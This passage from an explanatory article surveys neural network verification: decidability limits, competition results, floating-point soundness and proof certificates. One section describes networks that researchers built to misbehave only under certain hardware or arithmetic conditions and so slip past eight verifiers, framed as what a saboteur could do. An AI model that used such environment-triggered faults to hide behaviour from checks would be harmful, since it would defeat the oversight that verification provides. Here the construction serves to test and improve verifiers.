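Bollig presents a proof that this question is equivalent to one about networks. The networks may use ReLUs, sigmoids, tanh and a logarithmic variant of the ReLU, ln(1 + max(0, z)). In one direction, we can write y = σ(z) as y·(1 + eᶻ) = eᶻ. In the other, the activation functions can be combined to give the logarithm. For r between 0 and 1,

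σ⁻¹(r) − 2·tanh⁻¹(r) + ln(1 + r) = ln r

We can then define the exponential from the logarithm, and use both to define multiplication, because x·y = e^(ln x + ln y) for positive numbers. An algorithm that decides whether any statement about these networks is true would therefore settle Tarski's question.

In practice, the difficulty arises in borderline cases, where a property holds with no margin. For example, the sigmoid function σ satisfies σ(x) + σ(−x) = 1 for every x. If we divide the range from 0 to 1 into 250 equal pieces and bound each piece with intervals, we can prove that the sum is at least 0.999. But however many pieces we use, this method can't prove that the sum is at least 1, because the lower bound on a piece from a to b is 1 − (σ(b) − σ(a)), which is always less than 1. A line of algebra proves it in this example, but no known method can decide every such case.

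### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network updates a list of numbers, called its hidden state, after each item it reads. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLUs in its state and a sigmoid output, whether some string of letters makes the output reach 0.5.

The proof uses Post's correspondence problem, which no algorithm can solve in general. Each card in a set has one string of digits on its top half and another on its bottom half. The problem is to decide whether some sequence of cards, with repeats allowed, spells the same string along the top and the bottom. For example, if card a has 10 above 101 and card b has 110 above 10, then a followed by b spells 10110 on both halves.

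A network can store each string as a fraction. For every new digit it halves the fraction, then adds ½ if the digit is 1.

| Cards read | Top string | Top fraction | Bottom string | Bottom fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 1/4 | 101 | 5/8 |
| a, b | 10110 | 13/32 | 10110 | 13/32 |

Bollig builds the network from automata that move between states at random and uses their probabilities as the fractions. The network's output reaches 0.5 only if the two fractions are equal, so finding a string that produces this output solves the card problem.

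The proof assumes strings of any length and exact arithmetic, since a string of n digits needs a fraction with n binary places. If the length is limited, only finitely many strings need to be checked. If the precision is fixed, the oldest digits are eventually lost, and the network can no longer distinguish long strings that differ only at the start.

Fixed precision makes the problem decidable even for strings of any length. A hidden state of b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values, so a string of more than 2ᵇ letters must return the network to an earlier state. Removing the letters read in between does not change the final output, so checking strings of up to 2ᵇ letters is enough. This is seldom practical, because even a hidden state of ten 32-bit numbers has 2³²⁰ possible values.

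### Transformers

The transformer, the design behind large language models, generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using all the text so far to choose the next token, until it produces an end marker. Bollig notes that the general architecture is Turing-complete, meaning it can imitate any computer program. Therefore, no algorithm can decide, for every transformer and every input, whether the end marker will ever appear, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem.

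This result also requires text that can grow without limit, and Bollig's definitions treat the network's numbers as exact. Fixing the precision isn't enough to apply the argument used for recurrent networks, because the growing text serves as additional memory. Limiting the text's length does make the question decidable, because only finitely many texts are then possible. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ texts of 1,000 tokens. Bollig knows of only a few studies on verifying transformers, and says that finding versions of them for which interesting properties are decidable remains an open task.

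### What a complete verifier can promise

| Network | Possible guarantee |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward with ReLUs | A proof or a counterexample for every linear property, possibly after exponential time |
| Feed-forward with sigmoid or tanh | A verdict on any bound that the output clearly meets or breaks, with no known general method for borderline cases |
| Recurrent, exact arithmetic, strings of any length | No complete verifier exists. A search will find a counterexample if there is one, but may otherwise run forever. |
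| Recurrent, with fixed precision or a length limit | A verdict in principle, after checking a number of states or strings that may be astronomical |
| Transformer, exact arithmetic, unlimited text | No complete verifier exists for the question of whether it stops |
| Transformer with a limit on text length | A verdict in principle, after checking finitely many texts |

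## What has been proved about real networks, and how large are they?

Researchers have most often verified a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. They make up the ACAS Xu benchmark, on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex in 2017. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the state of the aircraft, and its five outputs are scores for the possible advisories. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

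Researchers check four of the benchmark's ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original running times ranged from seconds to days, and some queries did not finish. The 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds per query. Three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and nnenum, answered all 186 within that limit, and nnenum did so without a graphics processor. They proved that the property held in 139 queries and found counterexamples in the other 47.

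So a quarter of the properties are false. A counterexample is a state of the aircraft in which a network gives advice that the property forbids. That advice doesn't necessarily lead to a collision, because each property concerns one advisory and the network issues new ones as the aircraft move. For the same reason, a proof of the property doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart.

### From one advisory to a whole encounter

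Proving that the aircraft stay apart requires verifying the network together with a model of the aircraft and the pilot. This is called closed-loop verification because the network's output affects its next input. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes that year's results from a friendly competition on such problems. One of the problems is VerticalCAS, a closed-loop version of a related system that tells pilots to climb or descend.

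VerticalCAS has nine networks, one for each advisory that the pilot may have received one second earlier. Each network has five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs. At the start, an intruder is 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending towards it. The specification requires the vertical gap to stay above 100 feet for the next ten seconds.

The pilot can follow an advisory to climb with an upward acceleration of between a quarter and a third of gravity. The specification covers every choice the pilot might make, but the tools simplified this. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked a pilot who always chooses the middle acceleration and one who always chooses the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. They agreed on all eight cases:

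| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

No network could have met the specification at an initial descent rate of 28.5 feet per second. The strongest upward acceleration in the model is a third of gravity, about 10.7 feet per second squared. Even if the aircraft accelerates upward at this rate from the start, it descends 57 − 21.5 = 35.5 feet in two seconds, which leaves a gap of at most 97.5 feet.

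When the vertical gap between two aircraft is closing at 22.5 feet per second, the choice of advisory affects how close they come. Suppose the gap is 129 feet, the network immediately advises a climb, and the pilot accelerates at a quarter of gravity. After three seconds, the gap has shrunk to 97.7 feet. The model also includes an advisory to strengthen the climb, which fixes the acceleration at a third of gravity. Accelerating at that rate from the start would have kept the gap above 105 feet.

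An advisory can satisfy a reasonable property, such as "do not tell the pilot to descend towards the intruder", while the encounter still violates its specification, because the outcome also depends on the initial speed, the pilot's response and every later advisory.

These violations are not near-collisions, however, because the aircraft start 25 seconds away from losing their horizontal separation and the specification covers only the first ten seconds. The proofs also don't cover a pilot who responds quickly to one advisory and slowly to the next, as a real pilot might.

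### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, which covers networks on their own, took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools. α,β-CROWN came first again, followed by Vibecheck, PyRAT and NeuralSAT. The regular track, which consists of benchmarks that at least half of the participants voted for, grew from 16 benchmarks to 24 and had 3,373 queries about 467 networks.

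Developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck, a new tool, in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. It combines several methods described earlier, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Its second place is evidence that an AI system can write a competitive verifier, but not that the verifier is sound. The competition doesn't require tools to supply proofs that others can check, so a false claim to have proved a property may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample.

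A much simpler tool, SuperSimple, finished ninth. It looks for a counterexample by gradient descent, then tries to prove the property with linear bounds, without splitting the problem into cases. It is meant partly to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to be useful for measuring progress.

The competition also introduced a new version of the VNN-LIB format, which, unlike the old one, can express properties that involve several networks or apply one network more than once. Monotonicity, for example, means that a larger input should give a larger output, so checking it requires comparing a network's outputs on two inputs. Four new benchmarks exist only in the new format, and they include 50 queries about monotonicity in the ACAS Xu networks.

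### What the tools settled in 2025

The 2025 results give a more detailed picture of what verifiers can prove. All the tools ran on rented computers of equal cost. The organisers scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool received 100, which gave a benchmark with 12 queries as much weight as one with 1,080. They awarded no bonus for speed. These are the results for the regular track:

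| Tool | Score | Queries answered | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 2,575 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 2,437 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 2,092 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 1,872 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 1,101 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 1,596 | 810 | 786 |

A seventh tool, SobolBox, came last. It answers "proved" when its search of the inputs finds no violation, which its author acknowledges is unsound.

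α,β-CROWN answered about 95% of the 2,699 queries in the track. All 124 that it left open were about image classifiers. But the 95% depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks. A single one, safeNLP, supplied 1,080 of the answers, and its networks have only about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs each.

The safeNLP networks classify sentences, for example by whether a user is asking if they are talking to a robot. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the small network classifies the list. Each box in the benchmark encloses the lists for variations of a sentence that keep its meaning. The property to prove is that every point in the box gets the right class, which was true for 433 boxes and false for 647. The proofs cover only the small network, not the language model, and a counterexample may be a point that no actual sentence produces.

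Verifiers also refuted almost every property in a benchmark on traffic signs. Its three networks classified between 81.5% and 96.5% of German test signs correctly. The benchmark used three images for each network and five limits on how far the pixels could change, for 45 queries in total. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 43 and proved none.

Some proofs concern requirements that engineers might have. One benchmark tests whether a network that plans the output of a power grid stays within tolerances for quantities such as voltage and transmission-line load. α,β-CROWN answered 63 of its 69 queries, 58 of them with proofs. On another benchmark, it proved 68 properties about the stability of a drone controller and refuted the remaining 12. The whole network for that task has 275 parameters and includes a small network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The proofs therefore apply to the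 imitation, and someone would have to bound its error before applying them to the drone.

### Size is more than the number of parameters

The table compares five benchmarks. The last column gives α,β-CROWN's results in 2025.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Permitted inputs | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | A range for each input, set by the property | 186 of 186 (139 proofs) |
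| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Each colour value may change by up to 1/255 | 125 of 200 (125 proofs) |
| CIFAR-100 residual networks | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Images close to a test image | 129 of 200 (100 proofs) |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Both inputs between −2 and 2 | 32 of 32 (15 proofs) |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | Changes to anything from one pixel to all of them | 18 of 18 (17 proofs) |

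The lattice networks show that the number of parameters may matter little to how hard a network is to verify. The largest has 67 million parameters, but many are zero, and it has only two inputs. Five of the tools answered all 32 queries.

VGG-16, an image classifier, is the largest network in the table, but some of its queries allow only one pixel to change. In those queries, most ReLUs are likely to stay on or stay off for every allowed change, which leaves few cases to check. Each proof concerns changes to a single image, so the 17 proofs cover at most 17 images and don't show that VGG-16 is robust in general.

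The vision transformers are far smaller than the CIFAR-100 networks, yet α,β-CROWN answered a slightly smaller share of the queries about them. A transformer contains more kinds of non-linear operation than a ReLU network, and each kind needs its own bounds. The benchmark's proposers had made these transformers easier to verify by limiting them to two or three layers and replacing one standard operation with a simpler one. The permitted change of 1/255 is one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

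For these two image benchmarks, the proposers removed images that a simple method could already verify, so the shares don't estimate how often a random image can be verified. For the transformers, they also removed images for which a search quickly found a counterexample, which helps explain why none of the 125 answers is a counterexample.

NNV reported 190 proofs on the CIFAR-100 networks, more than any other tool. But when the organisers allowed a tiny tolerance for rounding, counterexamples from other tools contradicted 19 of them.

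### Sharing the work between processors

Memory limits the size of the networks a verifier can handle. The usual software for bound propagation has to fit the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds into the memory of a single graphics processor. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* tests two ways of dividing them between two processors, both taken from the training of large models.

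In tensor parallelism, each processor stores half of each weight matrix and does half the calculation. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 units, this reduced peak memory from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes per processor. The layer has more than a billion weights, but the experiment measured memory use and didn't prove anything about a trained network of that size.

The method loses much of its precision in deeper networks. Computing tight bounds on each ReLU's input would require the processors to exchange data at every step, so the researchers used interval bounds, which are looser. On a small six-layer network, the final bounds differed from those computed on a single processor by up to 792. They were still sound, but probably far too loose to prove anything useful.

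In fully sharded data parallelism, each processor also stores half of the weights, but assembles each layer's full matrix just before using it and discards it afterwards. Because the calculation doesn't change, the bounds are identical to the last bit. Peak memory fell by between 34% and 39% on wide networks. The researchers used this method with branch and bound to complete one proof for the larger CIFAR-100 network.

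They also found that during branch and bound, the adjustable slopes α take up more memory than the weights, because the verifier needs a set of slopes for each subproblem it processes at once. Dividing the weights among processors leaves these slopes on each one, so it doesn't remove the main limit on difficult proofs.

### Networks that control physical systems

The controllers in closed-loop verification are even smaller. In the 2026 competition that included VerticalCAS, every controller had at most a thousand neurons and at most five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues compared four tools on the same 12 problems as in 2025, and the set of solved problems barely changed.

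One of the easier problems is verifying a cruise controller with five layers of 20 neurons. When the car ahead suddenly brakes, the controller has to keep a distance of at least 10 plus 1.4 times its own car's speed for five seconds. All four tools proved that it does, for a range of starting positions and speeds, in under four seconds.

Longer periods are difficult to verify because errors in the bounds can accumulate. Suppose a system is in state x, its controller outputs u = −0.5x, and the next state is x + u. Each step halves the state, so any state that starts between −1 and 1 is within 0.001 of zero after ten steps. But a verifier that tracks only the separate ranges of x and u, and not the relation between them, adds the range −1 to 1 to the range −0.5 to 0.5 and computes bounds of −1.5 and 1.5 for the next state. After ten such steps, the bounds are about −58 and 58.

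The competing tools track much of this dependence but lose some of it. On a spacecraft-docking problem, simulations stayed stable, but CORA's bounds grew until they were useless. JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of initial velocities. No tool solved the original problem, partly because the speed limit in its specification is non-linear.

Verification tools gave very different results for a drone with 12 state variables. The task was to prove that the controller brings the drone to a target altitude within five seconds and keeps it there. CORA took 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach, which divided the initial states into 1,024 parts, took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only when the starting range for each of six variables was reduced to one hundredth of its width.

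The tools can also find failures. Three of them showed that an aeroplane controller can violate its specification, each with a single simulated flight from a bad starting state.

### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it differently. In training with interval bound propagation, the computer passes a box of inputs around each example through the network and calculates the loss from the worst output in the resulting interval, rather than from the output for the example itself. Gradient descent then pushes the weights towards values that keep the intervals narrow.

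For example, suppose x lies between 0.9 and 1.1. The formula 10·ReLU(x) − 9·ReLU(x) then equals x, but interval bounds treat the two terms separately and give a lower limit of 9 − 9.9 = −0.9. A single ReLU(x) computes the same function and gives the exact limit, 0.9. Unlike ordinary training, interval training favors the single ReLU.

Training for narrow intervals can also restrict what the network learns. As shown earlier, no ReLU network can compute |x| with exact interval bounds on every range around 0. If a task requires functions like this, such training may reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs.

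Of the two vision transformers in the table, the one trained partly with interval bounds classified 62.2% of ordinary test images correctly, and the other 59.8%. But the networks also had different numbers of layers, and the developers trained the less accurate one to withstand changes twice as large, so interval training may still have reduced accuracy.

The navigation problem in the closed-loop competition is a better test of the effect on verification time. It requires a robot to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal within six seconds. Its proposers trained two controllers of the same size, one in the standard way and one on sets of states instead of single states. The second method is related to interval training but doesn't use plain intervals.

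| Tool | Time to verify the standard controller | Time to verify the set-trained controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | 412 seconds | 2.3 seconds |
| CROWN-Reach | 135 seconds | 22 seconds |
| JuliaReach | no proof | 7.6 seconds |
| immrax | no proof reported | 33 seconds |

CROWN-Reach had to divide the initial states into 640 parts for the standard controller but only 25 for the set-trained one. (immrax assumed that the controller reacts continuously, while the others updated its output every 0.2 seconds.)

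Training can't guarantee that a network will satisfy a property. One VNN-COMP benchmark has nine image classifiers, three trained normally, three with interval bounds and three with sets. α,β-CROWN still refuted 131 of the 180 properties and proved only 22.

### A use in aviation

Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft systems, contributed a benchmark to VNN-COMP as a realistic example for future aircraft. The networks in the benchmark use sensor readings taken over time to estimate how much longer a part such as a bearing, pump or engine will last. Airlines could use such estimates to replace parts only when necessary, and pilots could use them during a flight.

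The three networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters and take 400 to 800 inputs. Collins specified three kinds of property:

- **Robustness:** the estimate must remain stable when between 2 and 16 inputs change by 5% to 40%.
- **Monotonicity:** the estimate must move in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%.
- **If-then rules:** the estimate must fall within a given range whenever the readings fall within given ranges.

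Six of the seven tools in 2025 answered all 62 queries, with 39 proofs and 23 counterexamples. Current verifiers can therefore handle networks of this size, even though these networks have many more inputs than ACAS Xu.

Companies need approval from certification authorities before they can use machine learning in safety-critical parts of an aircraft. Collins regards checks of correctness and robustness as crucial for showing that a network has no unintended functions. In 2023, Collins and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a joint report on formal methods for this purpose. A proof could help support the case for approval, but the robustness and monotonicity properties in the benchmark apply only around particular recorded inputs, so proving them leaves most possible inputs unchecked.

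A second Collins benchmark has a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs. α,β-CROWN and PyRAT answered all six of its queries, each time with a counterexample. The properties are therefore false, so Collins would have to change the network or the requirements rather than use a faster verifier.

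## Does the proof hold for the network that actually runs?

Verifiers usually prove properties of the network as a function on the real numbers. The computer that runs the network uses floating-point arithmetic, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits and rounds results to fit. A property proved for the function may therefore not hold for the program.

In floating-point arithmetic, unlike in real arithmetic, the order of additions can change the result. A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so just above 2⁵³ (about 9 quadrillion) it can represent only even whole numbers. 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of these and rounds to 2⁵³. So (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 gives 2⁵³, but 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) gives 2⁵³ + 2.

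Rounding can give a network the wrong output. Bollig's formula max(0, x₁ − x₂) + max(0, x₂) − max(0, −x₂) provably returns the larger of any two real numbers. But when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2⁵³, a computer using 64-bit floating-point numbers rounds x₁ − x₂ to 2⁵³, then subtracts 2⁵³ and returns 0 instead of 1. In the 16-bit format float16, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −2,048 produce the same error.

Rounding errors are usually much smaller, but they can still break a property that holds with little or no margin. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use in place of a sigmoid. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign never decreases as x increases, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for x = 15 and about 0.93749994 when x is 0.000003 larger.

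### Theoretical and practical soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output of the real-number function, and practically sound if they always contain every output the deployed program could produce. One input may have several possible outputs because the order of additions depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs processed together, and can even vary from run to run.

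A verifier that uses intervals can protect itself from its own rounding errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. This makes it theoretically sound. For 2⁵³ + 1 + 1, the result depends on the order of the additions:

| Order the verifier follows | Its interval | Contains both possible outputs, 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2? |
|---|---|---|
| (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 | 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 4 | yes |
| 2⁵³ + (1 + 1) | exactly 2⁵³ + 2 | no |

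Szász and colleagues proved that if the deployed program may add numbers in any order, there are always inputs and an order that give an output outside the verifier's interval. Zonotopes and straight-line bounds don't help, because for a plain sum they reduce to interval calculations. A verifier could get a safe lower bound by adding in the order that gives the lowest output, but the researchers suspect that finding this order is NP-hard. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always find it.

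They also tested eight verifiers, including MIPVerify and β-CROWN, on networks designed to exploit the gap. Each network recognised handwritten digits and had an added component that responded to how the computer did its arithmetic, not to the image. A network classified either 98.11% or 0.11% of the test images correctly, depending on the computing environment. One network failed on a graphics processor when given images one at a time, but worked on the same processor when given ten at once.

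A verifier passed the test if it certified none of the first 100 test images as robust. All eight verifiers passed on the easiest of the networks whose output depends on the order of additions, and four passed on a harder one. None passed on the hardest, or on a network whose output depends on arithmetic precision. Szász and colleagues attribute the four passes on the harder network to luck, because they proved that the methods used offer no guarantee.

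These networks show what a saboteur could do, not how often ordinary networks fail. The hardest one behaved normally in all eight environments where the researchers ran it, although a different order of additions would trigger the fault. The researchers do not offer a practically sound verifier, but they say bound propagation would be one if the deployed program always used the same precision, rounding rules and order of additions, and the verifier followed them exactly.

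### Leaving room for rounding

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) looked for failures in networks that nobody had tampered with. Murray tested a certifier that is itself formally verified and calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. For each rival class, the certifier calculates the margin m by which the winning score exceeds the rival's. It also uses a constant L that limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If m > L·ε for every rival, no input within distance ε can change the network's answer.

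L has to be valid for all inputs, so it usually overstates the change near any particular one. This overestimate doesn't always absorb rounding errors. Murray searched for pairs of inputs that the running network classifies differently, even though the certifier guarantees the same answer for both. He found such pairs for classifiers of handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the certified distances in these failures were far too small to matter. Lower precision produced failures at larger distances, some large enough to be meaningful for the images. The search was designed only to show that such failures exist, so the inputs were not necessarily natural.

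A certifier can prevent these failures by requiring a larger margin. Suppose rounding can change any computed margin by at most e. The margin measured at the original input may be too high by e, and rounding may lower the margin at a nearby input by another e. The condition therefore becomes m − 2e > L·ε. If m = 0.3, L = 2 and ε = 0.1, the original condition holds because 0.3 > 0.2. The stricter condition holds for e = 0.02 but not for e = 0.06.

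Murray derives limits on rounding error from the standard model of floating-point arithmetic, in which each operation has a small bounded error. A separate check ensures that no value becomes too large to store. He reports that certification remains practical with these additions. The theory covers ReLU networks but not those with sigmoid or tanh, because computing these functions introduces further rounding errors.

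### Verifying the code

Another approach is to verify the program that will run instead of the function it approximates. Tools for verifying ordinary software already model floating-point arithmetic, so in principle they can do this. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The researchers already knew that 450 of the programs met their specifications and 462 did not.

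Some of these answers came from trying every possible input. Dijkstra's multiplier had too many inputs for this, but a function of one 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion. In the 32-bit versions of mathematical functions such as the exponential and the sine, 16 of 58 properties that hold in real arithmetic failed.

On average, the tools gave the correct verdict for 11% of the programs, a wrong one for 3%, and none for the rest, so about one verdict in five was wrong. They couldn't reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them the code of mathematical functions they don't fully support, such as tanh, made little difference. However, most of the tools improved greatly between 2023 and 2024, after Manino and colleagues released an earlier version of the benchmark.

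For now, engineers can verify a fairly large network as a real-number function, or a very small piece of one as code. A margin like Murray's could connect the two if someone can bound the rounding error of the whole network.

### When verifiers give wrong verdicts

Rounding also makes verifiers hard to judge. Kaulen and colleagues reran the counterexamples from VNN-COMP 2025 and report that the same input sometimes gave different outputs on different hardware, so a counterexample found on one machine did not always violate the property on another. They therefore scored the results twice, once with no tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to 0.000001.

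| Tool | Incorrect results, no tolerance | Incorrect results, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 |

The figures include cases in which a tool answered "violated" without supplying a valid counterexample, but the increases in the last column come from claimed proofs. For example, NeuralSAT had 1,382 accepted proofs without the tolerance and 1,370 with it.

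Those 12 proofs may still be correct, because a tolerance changes what counts as a counterexample. For example, the network y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1, has a minimum of exactly 0. The property y ≥ 0 is therefore true, but with a tolerance of 0.000001 the input (0, 0) counts as a counterexample.

Ladner and colleagues describe the stricter rule that the organisers adopted in 2026. A counterexample can discredit another tool's proof only if it violates the property, with no tolerance, when the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the output misses a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still earns its points, but the counterexample doesn't count against other tools' proofs.

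Under this rule, α,β-CROWN and CORA each had one incorrect result or missing counterexample, nnenum had 58, NeuralSAT had 94, and Agate, an early version of a new tool, had 955. The rule makes the scoring repeatable, but the organisers' software also rounds its numbers, so the answer in borderline cases still depends on the computer.

### Networks with planted counterexamples

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) is designed to expose false claims of proof that no other tool refutes. The researchers chose counterexamples in advance and trained networks to misclassify those points while classifying everything around them correctly. They then attacked the networks with strong search methods and kept only the counterexamples that the attacks missed. This left 206 counterexamples in 26 small networks.

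They mixed these problems with ordinary ones so that developers couldn't assume every property was false. But in the version used at VNN-COMP 2025, every instance has a counterexample, so a "proved" answer almost certainly indicates a bug.

The original benchmark exposed errors in three verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported false proofs for networks with average pooling, a layer that slides a window across an image and averages the values inside it. Both tools relied on the same software library, which treated every window as moving by its own width. Because they shared this error, their agreement was no evidence that the proofs were right. The library's developers have since corrected it.

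The 2023 version of Marabou reported as proved all the false properties of one tanh network, 90% of those of one vision transformer, and all of those of another. Its developers suspect a problem in how it works with Gurobi, but the exact cause is unknown. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported no false properties as proved, although neither could handle the transformers.

SoundnessBench is still a set of tests, so Dijkstra's point applies to it: a verifier that passes may have other bugs.

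### Certificates that a simple program can check

A verifier can instead supply each proof with evidence, called a certificate, that a separate program checks. Users then need to trust only the checker, which can be much simpler than the verifier. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that verifiers are usually too complex for anyone to prove them correct.

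*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes the certificate as a tree that repeats the verifier's case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers for its linear constraints, and this list proves that the branch contains no counterexample. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), the multipliers prove that the constraints contradict each other if none is negative, all the variables cancel when we add up the multiplied constraints, and the resulting right-hand side is negative.

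For example, we can certify that y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) never reaches −0.25 or less for inputs between 0 and 1. The two cases are the same as in the earlier proof:

| Case | Constraints on a counterexample | Multipliers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ x₂ | 2x₂ ≤ −0.25 and −x₂ ≤ 0 | 1, 2 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |
| x₁ ≤ x₂ | x₁ + x₂ ≤ −0.25, −x₁ ≤ 0 and −x₂ ≤ 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 ≤ −0.25 |

Both totals are impossible, so neither case contains a counterexample. The checker also has to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the constraints follow from the network.

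The verifier can find the multipliers by any method, including fast floating-point arithmetic, and then write them as fractions for the checker to test exactly. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) takes this approach. If a rounding error turned the 2 in the table into 1.999, x₂ would no longer cancel and the checker would reject the certificate. An error in the multipliers can therefore leave the verifier without a valid proof, but it can't make the checker accept a false one.

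The checker itself must be reliable. Marabou's built-in checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could affect its results. Researchers have since written a checker in a language that also let them prove it correct. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) calls this the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

The main drawback is that each branch needs its own list of multipliers. For the property that took Reluplex about 1.5 million splits, such a certificate would contain about 1.5 million lists. Many verifiers don't produce certificates, and VNN-COMP's organisers describe requiring them as a long-term goal.

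Certificates also do not close the gap between the function and the running program. They protect against bugs and rounding errors in the verifier, but they still prove a statement about real numbers. Murray found failures even though the certifier was formally verified and used exact arithmetic.

### An older dispute about program proofs

Long before anyone verified neural networks, critics questioned what a proof about a program can establish. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other mathematicians read its proof, discuss it and build on it. They argued that nobody would do this for proofs about programs because they are so long and tedious.

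Brian Cantwell Smith argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that a proof relates a program to a specification, and that the specification depends on somebody's model of the world. The proof can't show that the model is right. James Fetzer distinguished in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) between a program as an abstract object and a physical machine that runs it. He argued that logic can establish facts about the program, but claims about the machine need empirical evidence.

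Defenders of verification replied that they had never promised certainty about physical machines. Hoare had written in 1969 that the reliability of the electronics would still limit confidence in a proved program. A proof that rules out errors in the program is useful even if the hardware could fail.

Programs can now check proofs, which weakens the objection that nobody reads them. Murray developed his theorems with ChatGPT and used Claude Code to write about 9,000 lines of definitions and proofs for Rocq, one such program. Rocq checked every step, so he didn't have to trust either AI system's reasoning. He still had to read the definitions and the main theorems, which took many rounds of corrections before they expressed what he meant.

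Fetzer's distinction still holds, but proofs can mostly account for rounding errors. A published standard defines floating-point arithmetic exactly, so a program that uses it in a fixed order is also an abstract object that people can prove theorems about. Whether a particular chip follows the standard is an empirical question.

Most of these difficulties affect all software. Any verifier can have bugs, any chip can be faulty, any specification can rest on a wrong model, and any program that calculates with fractions may have to round them. Learned systems make some of them worse:

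- **The program is less definite.** C code can fix the order of its additions. The standard file format for networks leaves such details open, so one network can run as many slightly different programs.
- **People can't review the weights as they would code.** Even without a proof, a programmer may notice a suspicious line in ordinary code. Reading a network's weights seldom reveals what it will do.
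- **Training doesn't keep inputs away from the decision boundary.** Some inputs may lie so close to it that rounding changes the answer. A programmer can often avoid this problem. A sorting routine, for instance, only compares and moves numbers, so it never rounds them, and a proof that it works on real numbers also holds for the floating-point numbers it actually sorts.

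## Where does the specification come from?

Suppose a car has a network that reports whether each camera image shows a pedestrian. The specification should say that the network reports a pedestrian exactly when there is one. To give this to a verifier, someone would have to write down which lists of pixel values show a pedestrian. Nobody knows a formula for this, and if someone found one, the car could use it instead of the network.

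People therefore verify properties that they can write down, and these are usually weaker than what they want.

### Properties that people can write

Most of these properties fall into four kinds. In the table, f is the network, a is a recorded input, X is a set of permitted inputs, and ε, t and u are small numbers. Kaulen and colleagues describe all four benchmarks.

| Property | Formula | Benchmark |
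|---|---|---|
| Local robustness | If aᵢ − ε ≤ xᵢ ≤ aᵢ + ε for every i, then f gives x the same class as a | TinyImageNet: photographs in 200 classes |
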